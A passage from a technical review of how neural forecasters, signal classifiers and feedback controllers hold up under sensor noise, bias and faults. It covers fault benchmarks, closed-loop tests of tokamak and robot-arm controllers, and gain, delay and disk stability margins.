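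Fault augmentation trains the network on simulated sensor faults from the seven families that the benchmark does not score. It reduced degradation in every run on the traffic data, but its effect on the Beijing and turbine data varied from run to run. The largest improvement, −0.22 in one run on the Beijing data, came almost entirely from the unusually fragile PatchTST described above. The other four networks improved by 0.02 on average in that run.

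RevIN, which normalises each input window and reverses the normalisation on the forecast, increased degradation on every dataset in every run. On the traffic data it lowered the clean MSE by 0.050 to 0.063 but raised the MSE under the worst fault by 0.071 to 0.109. A test on clean data alone would have favoured it. The effect on GRU was especially large on the turbine data, where RevIN raised degradation by 0.35 to 0.40. Without RevIN, GRU was the most robust model on that dataset.

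Choosing among trained models by testing them on validation data with faults can help too. When Windmann and colleagues chose each method's settings this way, the benefit of fault augmentation grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data. This adds only a second validation run and leaves training unchanged, so it is worth trying first. However, the validation faults were the same eight that the benchmark uses for scoring, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faults.

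### Faults in the readings and in the mechanism

In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters on six datasets covering electricity transformers, electricity consumption and weather. The forecasters received 336 time steps and predicted the next 96. Each dataset was tested with four kinds of fault at five difficulty levels:

- **Shock:** a brief event, such as a spike, appears in the data and is shifted or stretched in time.
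- **Broken dependency:** a group of related channels shows a shared event, but with the wrong delays, strengths or signs.
- **Regime change:** the trend, cycle and variability change, and readings go missing around the change.
- **Cascade:** an error in one sensor spreads to other channels, which then lose readings.

Zhao and colleagues class the first two as faults in the observations and the last two as faults in the mechanism that generates the data.

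The shock raised the error by a median of about 3.7 per cent and the broken dependency by 0.1 per cent. The regime change raised it by about 18,000 per cent and the cascade by 1,400 per cent. The error grew at least tenfold in 884 cases, all of them with the regime change or the cascade.

The table shows six of the models. The robustness rank is based on the median percentage increase in error, with 1 as the most robust.

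| Model | Clean MSE | Clean rank | MSE under faults | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 1 | 21.6 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 2 | 162.7 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 3 | 83.2 | 21 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 12 | 0.775 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 14 | 0.780 | 2 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 21 | 129.5 | 4 |

Over all 21 models, the correlation between the clean ranking and the robustness ranking was −0.544, so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. However, a common weakness of relative scores is that they can rank an inaccurate model as robust. Repeating the last value (last row) gives the largest clean error and the fourth-largest error under faults, yet it ranks fourth for robustness.

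The last-value forecast also shows how extreme the faults are. It only repeats the latest reading, and its root mean squared error rises from 1.1 to 11.4, so the faults must have moved that reading by about 11 units. If the data are standardised, as is usual for these datasets, that is 11 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for the largest constant offset in SensorFault-Bench. A simple range check would probably catch many such readings before they reached a forecaster.

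These faults hardly affect GRU and LSTM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' internal state smooths the fault out, but saturation seems at least as likely an explanation. The values in that state always stay between −1 and 1, which limits the output however extreme the input becomes. A forecaster that normalises each window has no such limit, because reversing the normalisation scales its output back up. This would also explain why RevIN made GRU so much less robust on the turbine data.

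TS-Fault scores forecasts under the two mechanism faults against the original future values, which is correct for a sensor error but not for a real event. If a power grid really enters emergency operation, a forecaster should follow the change in load, but TS-Fault would count that forecast as an error. Its regime change fault therefore represents instruments that falsely indicate a new regime, which happens much less often than a real regime change.

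Zhao and colleagues modelled their test faults on documented failures in energy, finance and medicine, but constructed them instead of taking them from incident logs. They leave large-scale tests on field data to future work.

### Whether the two benchmarks conflict

Zhao and colleagues report that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under faults in the readings very well, with rank correlations of 0.925 for the shock and 0.952 for the broken dependency. The correlations are close to zero for the regime change and the cascade. In SensorFault-Bench, which also puts faults in the readings, the clean ranking was a poor guide to performance under faults. Most of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the correlations compare different things.

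The correlations of 0.925 and 0.952 appear to be between clean error and error under the fault, while the overall correlation of −0.544 is between clean error and the percentage increase in error. Ranking the 21 models by their percentage increase under the shock changes the correlation with clean accuracy from 0.925 to about −0.6, even though the forecasts are the same.

Both comparisons are possible for SensorFault-Bench too, using the results in the table of seven forecasters:

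| Data | Clean MSE and degradation | Clean MSE and MSE under the worst fault |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | −0.54 | 0.11 |
| Wind turbine | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | −0.32 | 0.64 |
| Traffic | −0.57 | 0.71 |

With only seven models, none of these correlations is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern resembles the one in TS-Fault. Accurate models tend to have lower errors under faults but lose a larger share of their accuracy.

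The correlations in the right-hand column are lower than 0.925 for two likely reasons. First, the faults in SensorFault-Bench are stronger than the shock and the broken dependency. Noise or an offset covers the whole input window and up to half the channels, whereas the shock affects only a short stretch. Second, the models' clean errors are often closer together in SensorFault-Bench. On the turbine data, the highest clean error is 19 per cent above the lowest, and the worst faults raise the models' errors by 6 to 32 per cent, which is enough to change their ranking. In TS-Fault, the highest clean error is 2.8 times the lowest, so an increase of a few per cent has little effect on the ranking.

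Testing on clean data is therefore a reasonable way to discard clearly inferior forecasters, but it is not enough to choose between good ones if the sensors may fail badly. For that choice, the error under the expected faults is more useful than either benchmark's relative score.

### Radio signals

Radio receivers can use a network to identify a signal's modulation, the way it carries information. In *Deep Meets Classical*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three modulation classifiers on 44,000 short simulated signals of 11 types. One is a convolutional network that takes the raw samples, another is a set of decision trees that takes 16 statistics calculated from those samples, and the third combines their outputs. After training, the researchers kept the weights fixed and altered the test signals. The table gives the percentage of signals identified correctly.

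| Change to the test signals | Network | Trees | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 49.6 | 55.9 |
| Sample rate off by 1% | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 |
| Fading, with one delayed copy | 40.9 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Added noise, 6 dB below the signal | 44.8 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
| Added noise, 3 dB below the signal | 35.1 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Carrier offset of 0.005 per sample | 36.4 | 31.2 | 35.1 |
| Carrier offset of 0.01 per sample | 31.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |

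Random guessing would give 9 per cent accuracy. The accuracies are low even on unchanged signals because the original signal-to-noise ratios range from −20 to +18 dB, and more than half are at 0 dB or below. The noise already in the signals also hides part of the damage from added noise. Adding noise 6 dB below the signal reduces an 18 dB signal-to-noise ratio to about 6 dB but hardly affects one that was already at −10 dB. Reporting accuracy separately for each original noise level would show the effect more clearly.

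The network is more robust to noise, but the trees are much more robust to fading. Carrier offset, which makes the signal rotate, does the most harm to both. Some of the trees' statistics are averages of powers of the signal, which largely cancel out as it rotates. If the offsets are in cycles per sample, the larger one turns the signal 1.28 times within the 128 samples.

Combining the two models does not always improve accuracy either. With the smaller carrier offset, the combination was less accurate than the network alone. Under fading, its accuracy was 47.0 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for a simple average of the two models' probabilities. The combination had learned from clean signals how much weight to give each model, and under fading it gave the network too much. On clean signals, it was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the simple average, so the average is a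 safer choice for a receiver that may encounter fading.

Yin and colleagues scale every signal to the same total power before classification. This removes any gain error that affects both radio channels equally, so that error needs no test. Unequal gains remain, and they are part of I/Q imbalance, which Han and colleagues included in their test. The Han system has a main classifier and a second stage that sometimes changes its output. Han and colleagues froze the system's weights and rules and tested it on 260,000 simulated signals of 26 types.

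| Condition | Main classifier (%) | With second stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| Larger carrier offsets (±0.003) | about 61 | more than 69 |
| Rician fading (one dominant path) | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| Rayleigh fading (no dominant path) | 44.5 | 46.6 |

The second stage improved accuracy by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points under mild and severe I/Q imbalance, about as much as on unaltered signals. Han and colleagues emphasise that it helped in all 11 conditions, but this compares two versions of the system and does not show that the system is robust. Under Rayleigh fading, the full system's accuracy was still 33 points lower than on unaltered signals.

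Both studies simulated the signals as well as the errors, and both leave tests with real transmissions to future work.

### Audio and heart signals

Scaling every input to the same power would also protect an audio classifier from errors in microphone gain, but it would remove any information that loudness carries. Testers can detect a reliance on loudness, like that of the singing detectors described earlier, by replaying the same recordings at several volumes. Adding noise to the recordings would not reveal it. If the network's inputs are natural logarithms, adding 0.69 to every value imitates a doubled gain.

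Heart signals are a partial exception to the lack of recorded faults, because PhysioNet's stress test database uses real electrode noise. But the noise and the heartbeats come from separate recordings, so the database cannot show how a loose electrode would distort the heartbeat itself, for example by weakening it.

### A blood oxygen sensor

*Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network for blood oxygen pressure* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2022) applies such a test to a single industrial product, a sensor from work with the company AISent that estimates the oxygen pressure in blood, for example during surgery. The sensor sends a pulse of light into the blood, which then glows briefly. The shape of the fading glow depends on the oxygen pressure and the temperature.

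Fitting a curve to the glow took too much computation for the sensor's small processor, so AISent used a neural network with only 22 hidden units and two output units. Its six inputs are the blood temperature and the average brightness in five short intervals after the pulse. The company had 21,650 measured curves from 16 types of probe, along with the true oxygen pressure from a precision instrument.

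Physicians considered an average error of up to 10 per cent safe. On clean data, the network's average error was 3.7 per cent. Arcaini and colleagues then altered the measured curves in six ways, raising the severity in small steps, and recorded the share of steps at which the average error stayed within the limit. If the error grows steadily with severity, these shares correspond to the following limits:

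| Alteration | Range tested | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 100 to 200% | Up to 180% |
| Attenuation | 100 to 50% | Down to 70% |
| Noise (standard deviation, in brightness units) | 0 to 50 | Up to 43 |
| Clock offset | 0 to 30 ms | Up to 26 ms |
| Clipped peak (in brightness units) | 4,000 to 1,300 | Down to about 1,800 |
| Lost end of the curve | 0 to 20 ms | Up to 2 ms |

The network tolerated a 30 per cent loss of brightness in all five intervals. But its average error exceeded the limit when the last 3 milliseconds of the curve were lost, which lowers only the fifth brightness value, by about 15 per cent. The network evidently depends on the ratios between the five values, which do not change when the same gain error affects them all. Testing only changes in overall brightness would not have revealed the network's main weakness.

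Averaged over the six alterations, the network stayed within the limit at 70 per cent of the severity steps. Under a stricter rule, which gives less credit the closer the error comes to 10 per cent, the same network scored 31 per cent. AISent uses the simpler rule because the physicians considered all errors below the limit equally safe.

But that limit applies to the average error, and a patient depends on individual readings. Even without alteration, 1,141 curves, more than one in twenty, had errors above 10 per cent. For a device used in surgery, a limit on the share of large errors would be more informative.

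To improve the network, Arcaini and colleagues then retrained it with altered curves. This raised the score from 70 to 78 per cent and lowered the clean error to 3.1 per cent, although the score for noise fell. AISent preferred another method, which averages the outputs of the original network and a second one trained on altered curves. This scored 79 per cent, with a clean error of 3.3 per cent. Both methods used the same kinds of alteration for training and testing, so the improvement may not extend to other faults.

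The second network did not help when the end of the curve was missing, and the score for oxygen pressure at the current blood temperature stayed at 14 per cent. AISent planned changes to the electronics, such as better cable shielding against noise, for alterations that retraining could not fix.

Arcaini and colleagues based the severity ranges on the company's knowledge of the sensor and report no comparison with recorded faults. The measured curves from the 16 types of probe allow a partial check on the gain errors because they already include real differences in brightness between probes. Training the network on 15 types and testing it on the sixteenth would show how well it works after a real change of probe.

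## Sensor noise and bias in a feedback loop

A controller's output affects its later sensor readings, and a persistent sensor error distorts each one. Like the thermostat described earlier, a controller can therefore do well on recorded inputs and still fail in use.

### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to hold the pressure in a pipe at 3 bar. Let x be the true pressure minus 3 bar. At each step the controller changes the pressure by u, so the next value of x is x + u. It calculates u from the sensor reading:

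u = −K·(g·x + b + n),

where g, b and n are the sensor's gain, bias and noise, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts. A neural network would compute u in a more complicated way, but close to the target its output is roughly linear too, and K is then the size of its slope. Putting the formula for u into x + u gives

next x = (1 − gK)·x − K·b − K·n.

Without noise, the pressure stops changing when u is zero, which happens at x = −b/g. This value does not depend on K, so every stable controller of this kind ends up with the same error. If g is 1 and the bias is 0.15 bar, the pressure settles at 2.85 bar while the sensor reads 3 bar. With K = 0.5, the controller lowers the pressure by 0.075 bar in the first step, 0.038 in the second and 0.019 in the third, and the changes over all steps add up to 0.15 bar. On a recording in which the pressure stays at 3 bar, the same bias would lower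 every command by 0.075 bar, and the tester could not tell where the pressure would settle.

In this formula, g multiplies only the deviation from 3 bar. A real gain error multiplies the full reading, so it also adds 3·(g − 1) bar to the bias. With a gain of 1.01 and a bias of 0.15 bar, the pressure therefore settles at 2.82 bar.

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − gK. The deviation shrinks to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so gK must lie between 0 and 2. If gK is between 1 and 2, the pressure overshoots the target at every step, but by less each time. If gK is above 2, the overshoot grows. The loop's stability margin is its distance from such a limit.

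Noise keeps the pressure moving around its final value. If g is 1, each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − K)² and adds K² times the sensor's noise variance. The variance stops changing when it reaches

K/(2 − K) × the sensor's noise variance.

The variance of x is a third of the sensor noise variance at K = 0.5 and three times that variance at K = 1.5. Apart from its sign, x is an exponentially weighted moving average of the noise. Quality engineers use this kind of average in control charts, and notes from Montana State University derive its variance in the same way.

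The table compares what a tester would measure on a recording with what happens in the loop. The noise columns give standard deviations as multiples of the sensor's noise.

| K | Noise in the command, on a recording | Noise in the pressure, in the loop | Steps to reduce a deviation tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 4 |
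| 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.36 | 22 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | Grows without limit | Never |

Raising K from 1.9 to 2.1 makes the loop unstable, but on the recording it makes the command only 11 per cent noisier, with no abrupt change at K = 2. K = 0.1 would also score best in a recorded test, for both noise and bias. In the loop, however, this controller has the same final bias error as the others and corrects real disturbances slowly. If a leak lowers the pressure by 0.02 bar at every step, the pressure settles 0.2 bar too low with K = 0.1 and only 0.04 bar too low with K = 0.5.

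These figures are for white noise. Slow noise behaves more like a bias, because the controller has time to follow it. With the correlated noise described earlier (φ = 0.95), the pressure noise at K = 0.1 rises from 0.23 to 0.82 times the sensor's noise. A low gain therefore gives much less protection than a white-noise test suggests.

### A biased measurement in a fusion device

The same effect occurs when a neural network controls a simulated tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a network to keep the plasma's stored energy and safety factor on target by adjusting its current, heating and shape every half second. Engineers use the safety factor to judge whether the plasma will stay stable.

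Choi and colleagues set the energy target to 270 megajoules (MJ) and ran the simulation for 100 seconds, then for another 100 seconds with a constant bias added to the energy measurement. They used the same random disturbances in every run. They report the final error in the measured energy, and subtracting the bias from the measured energy gives the true energy.

| Bias (MJ) | Measured energy (MJ) | True energy (MJ) | True energy relative to target |
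|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272.0 | 272.0 | +0.7% |
| −50 | 268.1 | 318.1 | +17.8% |
| −25 | 271.0 | 296.0 | +9.6% |
| +25 | 272.7 | 247.7 | −8.3% |
| +50 | 273.3 | 223.3 | −17.3% |

The test was meant to show whether the network responds to measurements or merely repeats memorised commands, and it clearly responds. Choi and colleagues count a target as met if the measured energy is within 5 per cent of it, and all five runs meet this limit. The four runs with a bias would fail if the limit were applied to the true energy. The more closely a controller follows its sensor, the more completely it reproduces the sensor's bias. To detect the bias, it would need other evidence, such as a second sensor or a heating power that does not fit the measured energy.

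The bias also affected the safety factor, which had no bias of its own. The safety factor ended 1.2 per cent below its target in the run without a bias and 4.2 per cent below with a bias of +50 MJ.

### Good scores on recordings, failures in the loop

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, explains that open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results mainly because an open-loop test scores a network in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that its own actions led to. A network that drifts towards the kerb has to steer back, but a recording of a good driver contains few examples of this.

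In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) trained a small network to assist an ordinary controller in moving a simulated joint. The network's mean squared error on the training data was only 0.0001, but 64 of 100 closed-loop runs diverged. Lippi attributes this to the network changing the distribution of its own inputs. However, the closed-loop task also required larger movements than the training data contained. One force on the joint grows with the cube of its displacement, and in the training movements this force was at most about 0.004, well below the noise. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of feedback and an unfamiliar task.

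*From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (Niu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compares five networks on the same task. The strength of the simulated plant's response to commands changes, and so does an outside disturbance. An expert controller that knows both values produced the training examples. Two networks learned to copy the expert's commands directly. They had normalised errors of 0.40 and 0.35 on recorded data, and each failed all four of its closed-loop trials. The other three estimated only the strength of the plant's response, and a fixed formula calculated the command. Their errors were 0.16 to 0.21, and they stayed stable. Error on recorded data therefore separated the networks that failed from those that stayed stable. Among the three stable ones, however, the lower the command error, the higher the tracking error in the loop.

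Results from self-driving cars are similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for seven systems. The open-loop measure was the distance between a system's predicted path and the reference path in the recording. The system with the smallest distance had the second-lowest closed-loop driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two measures, though the scores they list give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value differs significantly from zero.

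An open-loop score can predict closed-loop driving better if it also checks for collisions and progress along the route. Across eight systems, such a score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, though one very cautious system ranked third on recordings but fifth in closed-loop tests. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds barely lowers the score on a recording, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light, waiting and eventually running out of time. These comparisons used clean inputs, so they show that scores on recordings are an uncertain guide to closed-loop driving even when no sensor has failed.

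The effect of noise also depends on the equipment between the network and the machine. Many robot networks output a target position, which a simpler controller turns into a force. *Tune to Learn* (2026) proves for a single joint that random errors in the network's output cause a position variance proportional to that controller's stiffness divided by its damping. Doubling the stiffness at the same damping therefore doubles the variance, which a test of the network alone would not detect.

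### Robots that learn to discount a sensor

The clearest comparison of sensitivity on recorded data and in a feedback loop comes from simulated robot arms. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained networks to copy human operators in two tasks, fitting a square nut over a peg and moving a can. The networks' inputs include the object's position. Malili added Gaussian noise to this position during training, with a standard deviation between 6 and 24 millimetres, so the networks learned to give the reading less weight.

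They could do so because the arm's own position is also informative. Operators steer towards the object, so in the training data an arm that has moved left usually means that the object is on the left. Malili calls this second source of information an anchor. The network behaves as if it combined the two:

estimate = anchor + α·(reading − anchor), with α = V/(V + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and V is the variance of the anchor's error. In the can task, one type of network, a diffusion policy, behaves as if its anchor were wrong by about 7 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise, α is 49/(49 + 144) = 0.25, so a reading that is 10 millimetres off should move the estimate by only 2.5.

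To measure α, Malili took recorded situations, shifted the object's position by 5 millimetres in each direction, and compared the change in the network's actions with the change in those of a network trained without noise. Malili then calculated V from the networks trained with 12 millimetres of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels before training networks for those levels. The ten predictions had an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for a standard regression formula that estimates V from the demonstrations. In the nut task, the formula estimated the anchor's error at about 30 millimetres, several times what the networks' behaviour implied.

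Training with noise seems to work very well on recordings. In the can task, a diffusion policy trained with 24 millimetres of noise has an α of 0.09, so a 10-millimetre offset should move its aim by less than 1 millimetre.

#### The same networks in closed loop

Malili next let the networks control the arm for up to 400 steps, with a constant 10-millimetre offset in the reading, and recorded where the gripper began to close. Of 24 noise-trained networks, 15 could do the task and had an α far enough below 1 for the test to be informative. In all 15, the aim shifted by more than α times the offset.

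The protection disappears because the network now moves the arm. In the recordings, a human who could see the object had moved the arm, so the arm's position was inconsistent with the faulty reading. In closed loop, the network steers the arm towards its own faulty estimate, and the arm's position soon matches that estimate. Until the gripper touches the object, the network receives the same inputs as if the object really were 10 millimetres away.

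In a simplified calculation, the arm moves to the estimated position each round, and this position becomes the next anchor. After m rounds, the estimate has moved by a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ of the offset. With α = 0.25, this is 25 per cent after one round, 44 after two and 90 after eight. The error builds up as it does in the pressure loop, with α in place of K. A small α slows this build-up but does not reduce the final error.

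Malili had made a stricter prediction in advance, that every network would follow the offset fully. A network met this criterion if its shift was at least 80 per cent of the offset and closer to 100 per cent than to α. Eight of the 15 networks met it and the other seven fell in between, so Malili reports a mixed result.

A later check explains the in-between cases among the plain feed-forward networks. Malili moved the real object by 10 millimetres, with correct readings, and the aim moved by nearly the same amount as it had with the faulty sensor. The three in-between networks of this type followed the object only 60 to 81 per cent of the way, so they seemed partly protected only because they responded weakly to the object's position. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so the four in-between cases among them may have some real protection.

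The sluggishness has a cost even when the sensor is perfect. These are the results for diffusion policies in the can task:

| Noise in training | α on recordings | Success with correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The policy that is least sensitive to its sensor on recordings is also the worst at moving the can. Malili used α to predict the success rates of the policies at 9 and 18 millimetres before running them, and both predictions were correct to within 3 percentage points. But the amount of training noise predicts success equally well, so a low α may not be the cause.

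Noise training did not reliably help against fast noise either. With 12 millimetres of noise in the readings, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies beat the ones trained without noise. In the nut task, though, noise training raised the success rate of the feed-forward networks by 17 to 30 percentage points.

All of these results come from simulations of two tasks, with two training runs per setting and artificial noise that is mostly independent from one step to the next. The networks received object positions as numbers. Errors from a real camera depend on the viewing angle and what blocks the view, and Malili has not tested whether the formula for α holds for them. The explanation of why a constant offset gets through does not depend on these details, so it probably applies more widely.

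### Noise limits in three controllers

Niu and colleagues' controller has a sharp noise limit because of how its fixed formula calculates the plant's rate of change. The formula subtracts the previous reading from the current one and divides by the time between them, 0.0001 seconds. The controller had no failures with noise of up to 0.0001 in the main measurement, but at 0.001 its commands hit their limits and it failed the difficult case.

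The formula subtracts two noisy readings, which raises the noise by 41 per cent, and divides the result by 0.0001, which multiplies the noise by 10,000, so noise of 0.001 becomes 14. It then multiplies by 100 and by the network's estimate, which should be 10 when the plant responds most weakly. The command therefore has noise of about 14,000, more than the command's limit of 12,000. Niu and colleagues identify the differencing step as the main weakness and suggest filtering it. Taking the difference over ten steps would cut this noise to a tenth but delay the response to real changes. Perturbing only the network's inputs would have missed the problem, because the difference also enters the command directly.

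Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, tested two networks that steer groups of four simulated robots by camera and differ in the search method that tuned their weights. Without noise, the robots explored an average of 20.4 of a corridor's 22 sectors with the first network and 19.4 with the second. Díez and Aznar then added Gaussian noise to the images, at 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the signal range, and ran 100 episodes at each level. With the first network, the robots still explored 20.0 sectors at the highest noise level. With the second, the average fell to 18.7, 15.6 and 9.8 sectors as the noise increased.

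The second network already tended to turn more than the first, and noise strengthened this tendency until its robots circled or rotated on the spot. The share of time with collisions between robots rose from 2.0 per cent at the lowest noise level to 5.3 per cent at the highest. Energy use fell by 16 per cent because the robots travelled less, so a tester who recorded only energy would see an apparent improvement.

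A third test shows the problem with changing several things at once. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a network that controls the position of the plasma in another tokamak. In simulation without noise, the network kept the vertical position within 1 millimetre. With 2 centimetres of noise in the position, 6 kiloamperes of noise in the current and a delay of 2 milliseconds, the plasma oscillated moderately up and down but stayed within safe limits. This is useful evidence before a trial on the real machine, but it does not show whether noise or delay caused the oscillation. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because a filter that reduces noise also adds delay.

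### Running a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test needs a simulator or a safe test rig, and these steps:

1. Freeze the network and everything around it, including filters, delays and limits on the commands.
2. Choose starting states and outside disturbances, store them, and use the same set for every controller and every severity.
3. Run full episodes without perturbations.
4. Add a constant offset to one sensor at a time, in both directions.
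5. Remove the offset and add fast noise, at several levels.
6. Test combinations, including delay if the real system has any.
7. Score the true state and the result of the task, and count failed runs separately.

The perturbation should change only what the controller receives. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tests a control law for the flow around a cylinder this way, adding noise to the signal that the controller reads but calculating the score from the true lift and drag. Every noise level uses the same eight starting conditions and 200 control steps. The control law remained beneficial with noise of up to 59 per cent of the signal's natural scale.

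All inputs that depend on the faulty sensor must change together. Malili's networks receive the object's position both in the room and relative to the gripper, so each error must appear in both. If a network receives the last few readings, each reading must keep its original error as it moves through the history. The noise must also change at the sensor's rate. If a controller runs at 100 hertz and its sensor at 10, drawing new noise for every control step would let the controller average out noise that a real sensor would hold for ten steps.

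When the training data come from the same sensor, it is easy to forget to keep the controller fixed between tests. In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller (not a neural network) on a simulated pendulum from four starting positions. In the noisy test, they added noise to both the training data and the live measurements. The error was lower than in the noise-free test in three of the four cases, falling from 0.0212 to 0.0162 in one. Because the two tests used differently trained controllers, the comparison does not show how noise affects either one.

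Episodes must be long enough for the offset to take full effect. In the pressure example with K = 0.1, a test stopped after five steps would show only 41 per cent of the final error. Choi and colleagues waited 90 seconds after adding the bias and averaged over the last 10. Adding the offset partway through, as they did, also shows how the controller handles a sudden fault. An offset present from the start is more like a badly calibrated sensor.

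Testing offset and noise separately is worth the extra runs because the remedies differ. A slower controller or a filter reduces the effect of fast noise, while a constant offset requires recalibration or a second sensor. Tests with random noise are also weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who chooses each false reading to do the most harm.

#### Scoring the runs

A single score is rarely enough to assess how well a controller handles noise. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (2026) reports that the success rate of simulated arms fell as noise in the motors increased, then recovered at the highest noise level. The arms had become better at holding a position but no better at reaching it, and tests with stronger outside forces showed that the recovery was fragile. Useful measures for a controller include the final error, its spread, the size of the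 commands and how often they hit their limits.

Researchers should disclose when an average excludes failed runs. Lippi reports a mean tracking error of 0.122 with the network and 0.204 without it. The network seems to be an improvement by these averages alone, but they cover only the 36 runs that did not diverge.

Some episodes count as successes whatever the controller does. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 robot tasks were marked complete after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a network that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. The evaluation excludes these five tasks, and a person watches the recording of every claimed success.

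It also reports each success rate with a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works when successes are rare. For 0 successes in 195 episodes, the interval runs from 0 to 1.9 per cent, while the usual formula based on the bell curve would give a width of zero. Malili's 76 per cent comes from 91 successes in 120 episodes, and its interval runs from 67 to 83 per cent. Detecting a difference of a few percentage points between controllers therefore takes several hundred episodes or more, even with shared starting states.

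## Gain scaling and the stability margins of neural controllers

Multiplying a controller's input by a constant changes the gain of the whole feedback loop. In a pressure control loop, a deviation passes through the sensor, the controller, the valve and the pipe before it reaches the sensor again, and each multiplies it by some factor. The loop gain is the product of these factors, so near the target, a sensor that reads deviations 20 per cent too large affects stability in the same way as a valve that reacts 20 per cent too strongly. A tester can measure how much combined gain error the loop tolerates by raising the input gain until the loop oscillates.

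Several moderate errors can together use up the gain margin. If the sensor's gain is 5 per cent too high, the valve's 20 per cent and the pipe's 40 per cent, the loop gain is 1.05 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.76 times its design value.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers usually express a factor g in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ g, so a factor of 2 is 6 dB. The pressure loop in the previous section is stable while gK is below 2, so with K = 0.5 its upper gain margin is 4, or 12 dB.

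Some loops also have a lower limit on gain, because the machine is unstable without control. Suppose a deviation grows by 20 per cent per step on its own, and the controller subtracts g times the deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − g, so the deviation shrinks only if g is between 0.2 and 2.2. An attenuated sensor could therefore make an inverted pendulum fall over, whereas it only slows the pressure loop.

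The phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate. Suppose an engineer disconnects the loop at one point and feeds in a sine wave, which comes back with a different size and some lag. The controller acts against deviations, which reverses the wave's sign, so a further lag of half a cycle (180 degrees) puts the returning wave in step with the original. If it also has the same size, the reconnected loop keeps oscillating by itself. The phase margin is the extra lag that would cause this at the frequency f where the wave returns at its original size. The delay margin is the same lag as a time:

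delay margin = phase margin ÷ (360 × f).

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give an example with a phase margin of 29.1 degrees at 0.28 hertz, which corresponds to a delay margin of 0.29 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) uses both gain and delay margins to assess learned controllers.

### Changing gain and phase together

Testing gain and delay separately can miss a combination that makes the loop unstable. The table shows how the pressure loop with K = 0.5 behaves when the controller acts on old readings.

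| Age of the reading | Upper gain margin |
|---|---|
| Current | 4 |
| 1 step | 2 |
| 2 steps | 1.24 |
| 3 steps | Already unstable |

The loop tolerates either a two-step delay or a 50 per cent increase in gain, but it becomes unstable if both occur at once.

The disk margin covers such combinations. It describes a change in the loop by a complex number f, whose length is the gain factor and whose angle is the phase shift, so f = 1 means no change. The symmetric disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every

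f = (2 + δ) ÷ (2 − δ), where δ is a complex number with |δ| < α.

These values of f fill a disk that contains 1. Real values of δ change only the gain, which gives a guaranteed gain range from

(2 − α) ÷ (2 + α) to (2 + α) ÷ (2 − α).

Imaginary values change only the phase, by up to 2·arctan(α/2). A disk margin of 2/3 therefore guarantees stability for gains from 0.5 to 2 or phase shifts up to about 37 degrees, if only one of them changes. The limits are tighter when both change. If the gain rises by 50 per cent, the margin guarantees stability only for phase shifts up to 30 degrees.

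For a linear loop, an engineer can calculate the margin from L, the complex number that describes how the loop scales a sine wave and shifts its phase at each frequency. The disk margin is the smallest value of 2|1 + L| ÷ |1 − L| over all frequencies. It is small if L passes close to −1, the value at which the loop sustains an oscillation.

Seiler and colleagues also give an extreme example, a loop with good gain and phase margins when each is measured separately, but whose Nyquist curve passes very close to −1. The table compares it with their simpler example.

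| | Simple loop | Extreme loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 0 to 3.6 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| Phase margin | 29° | 45° |
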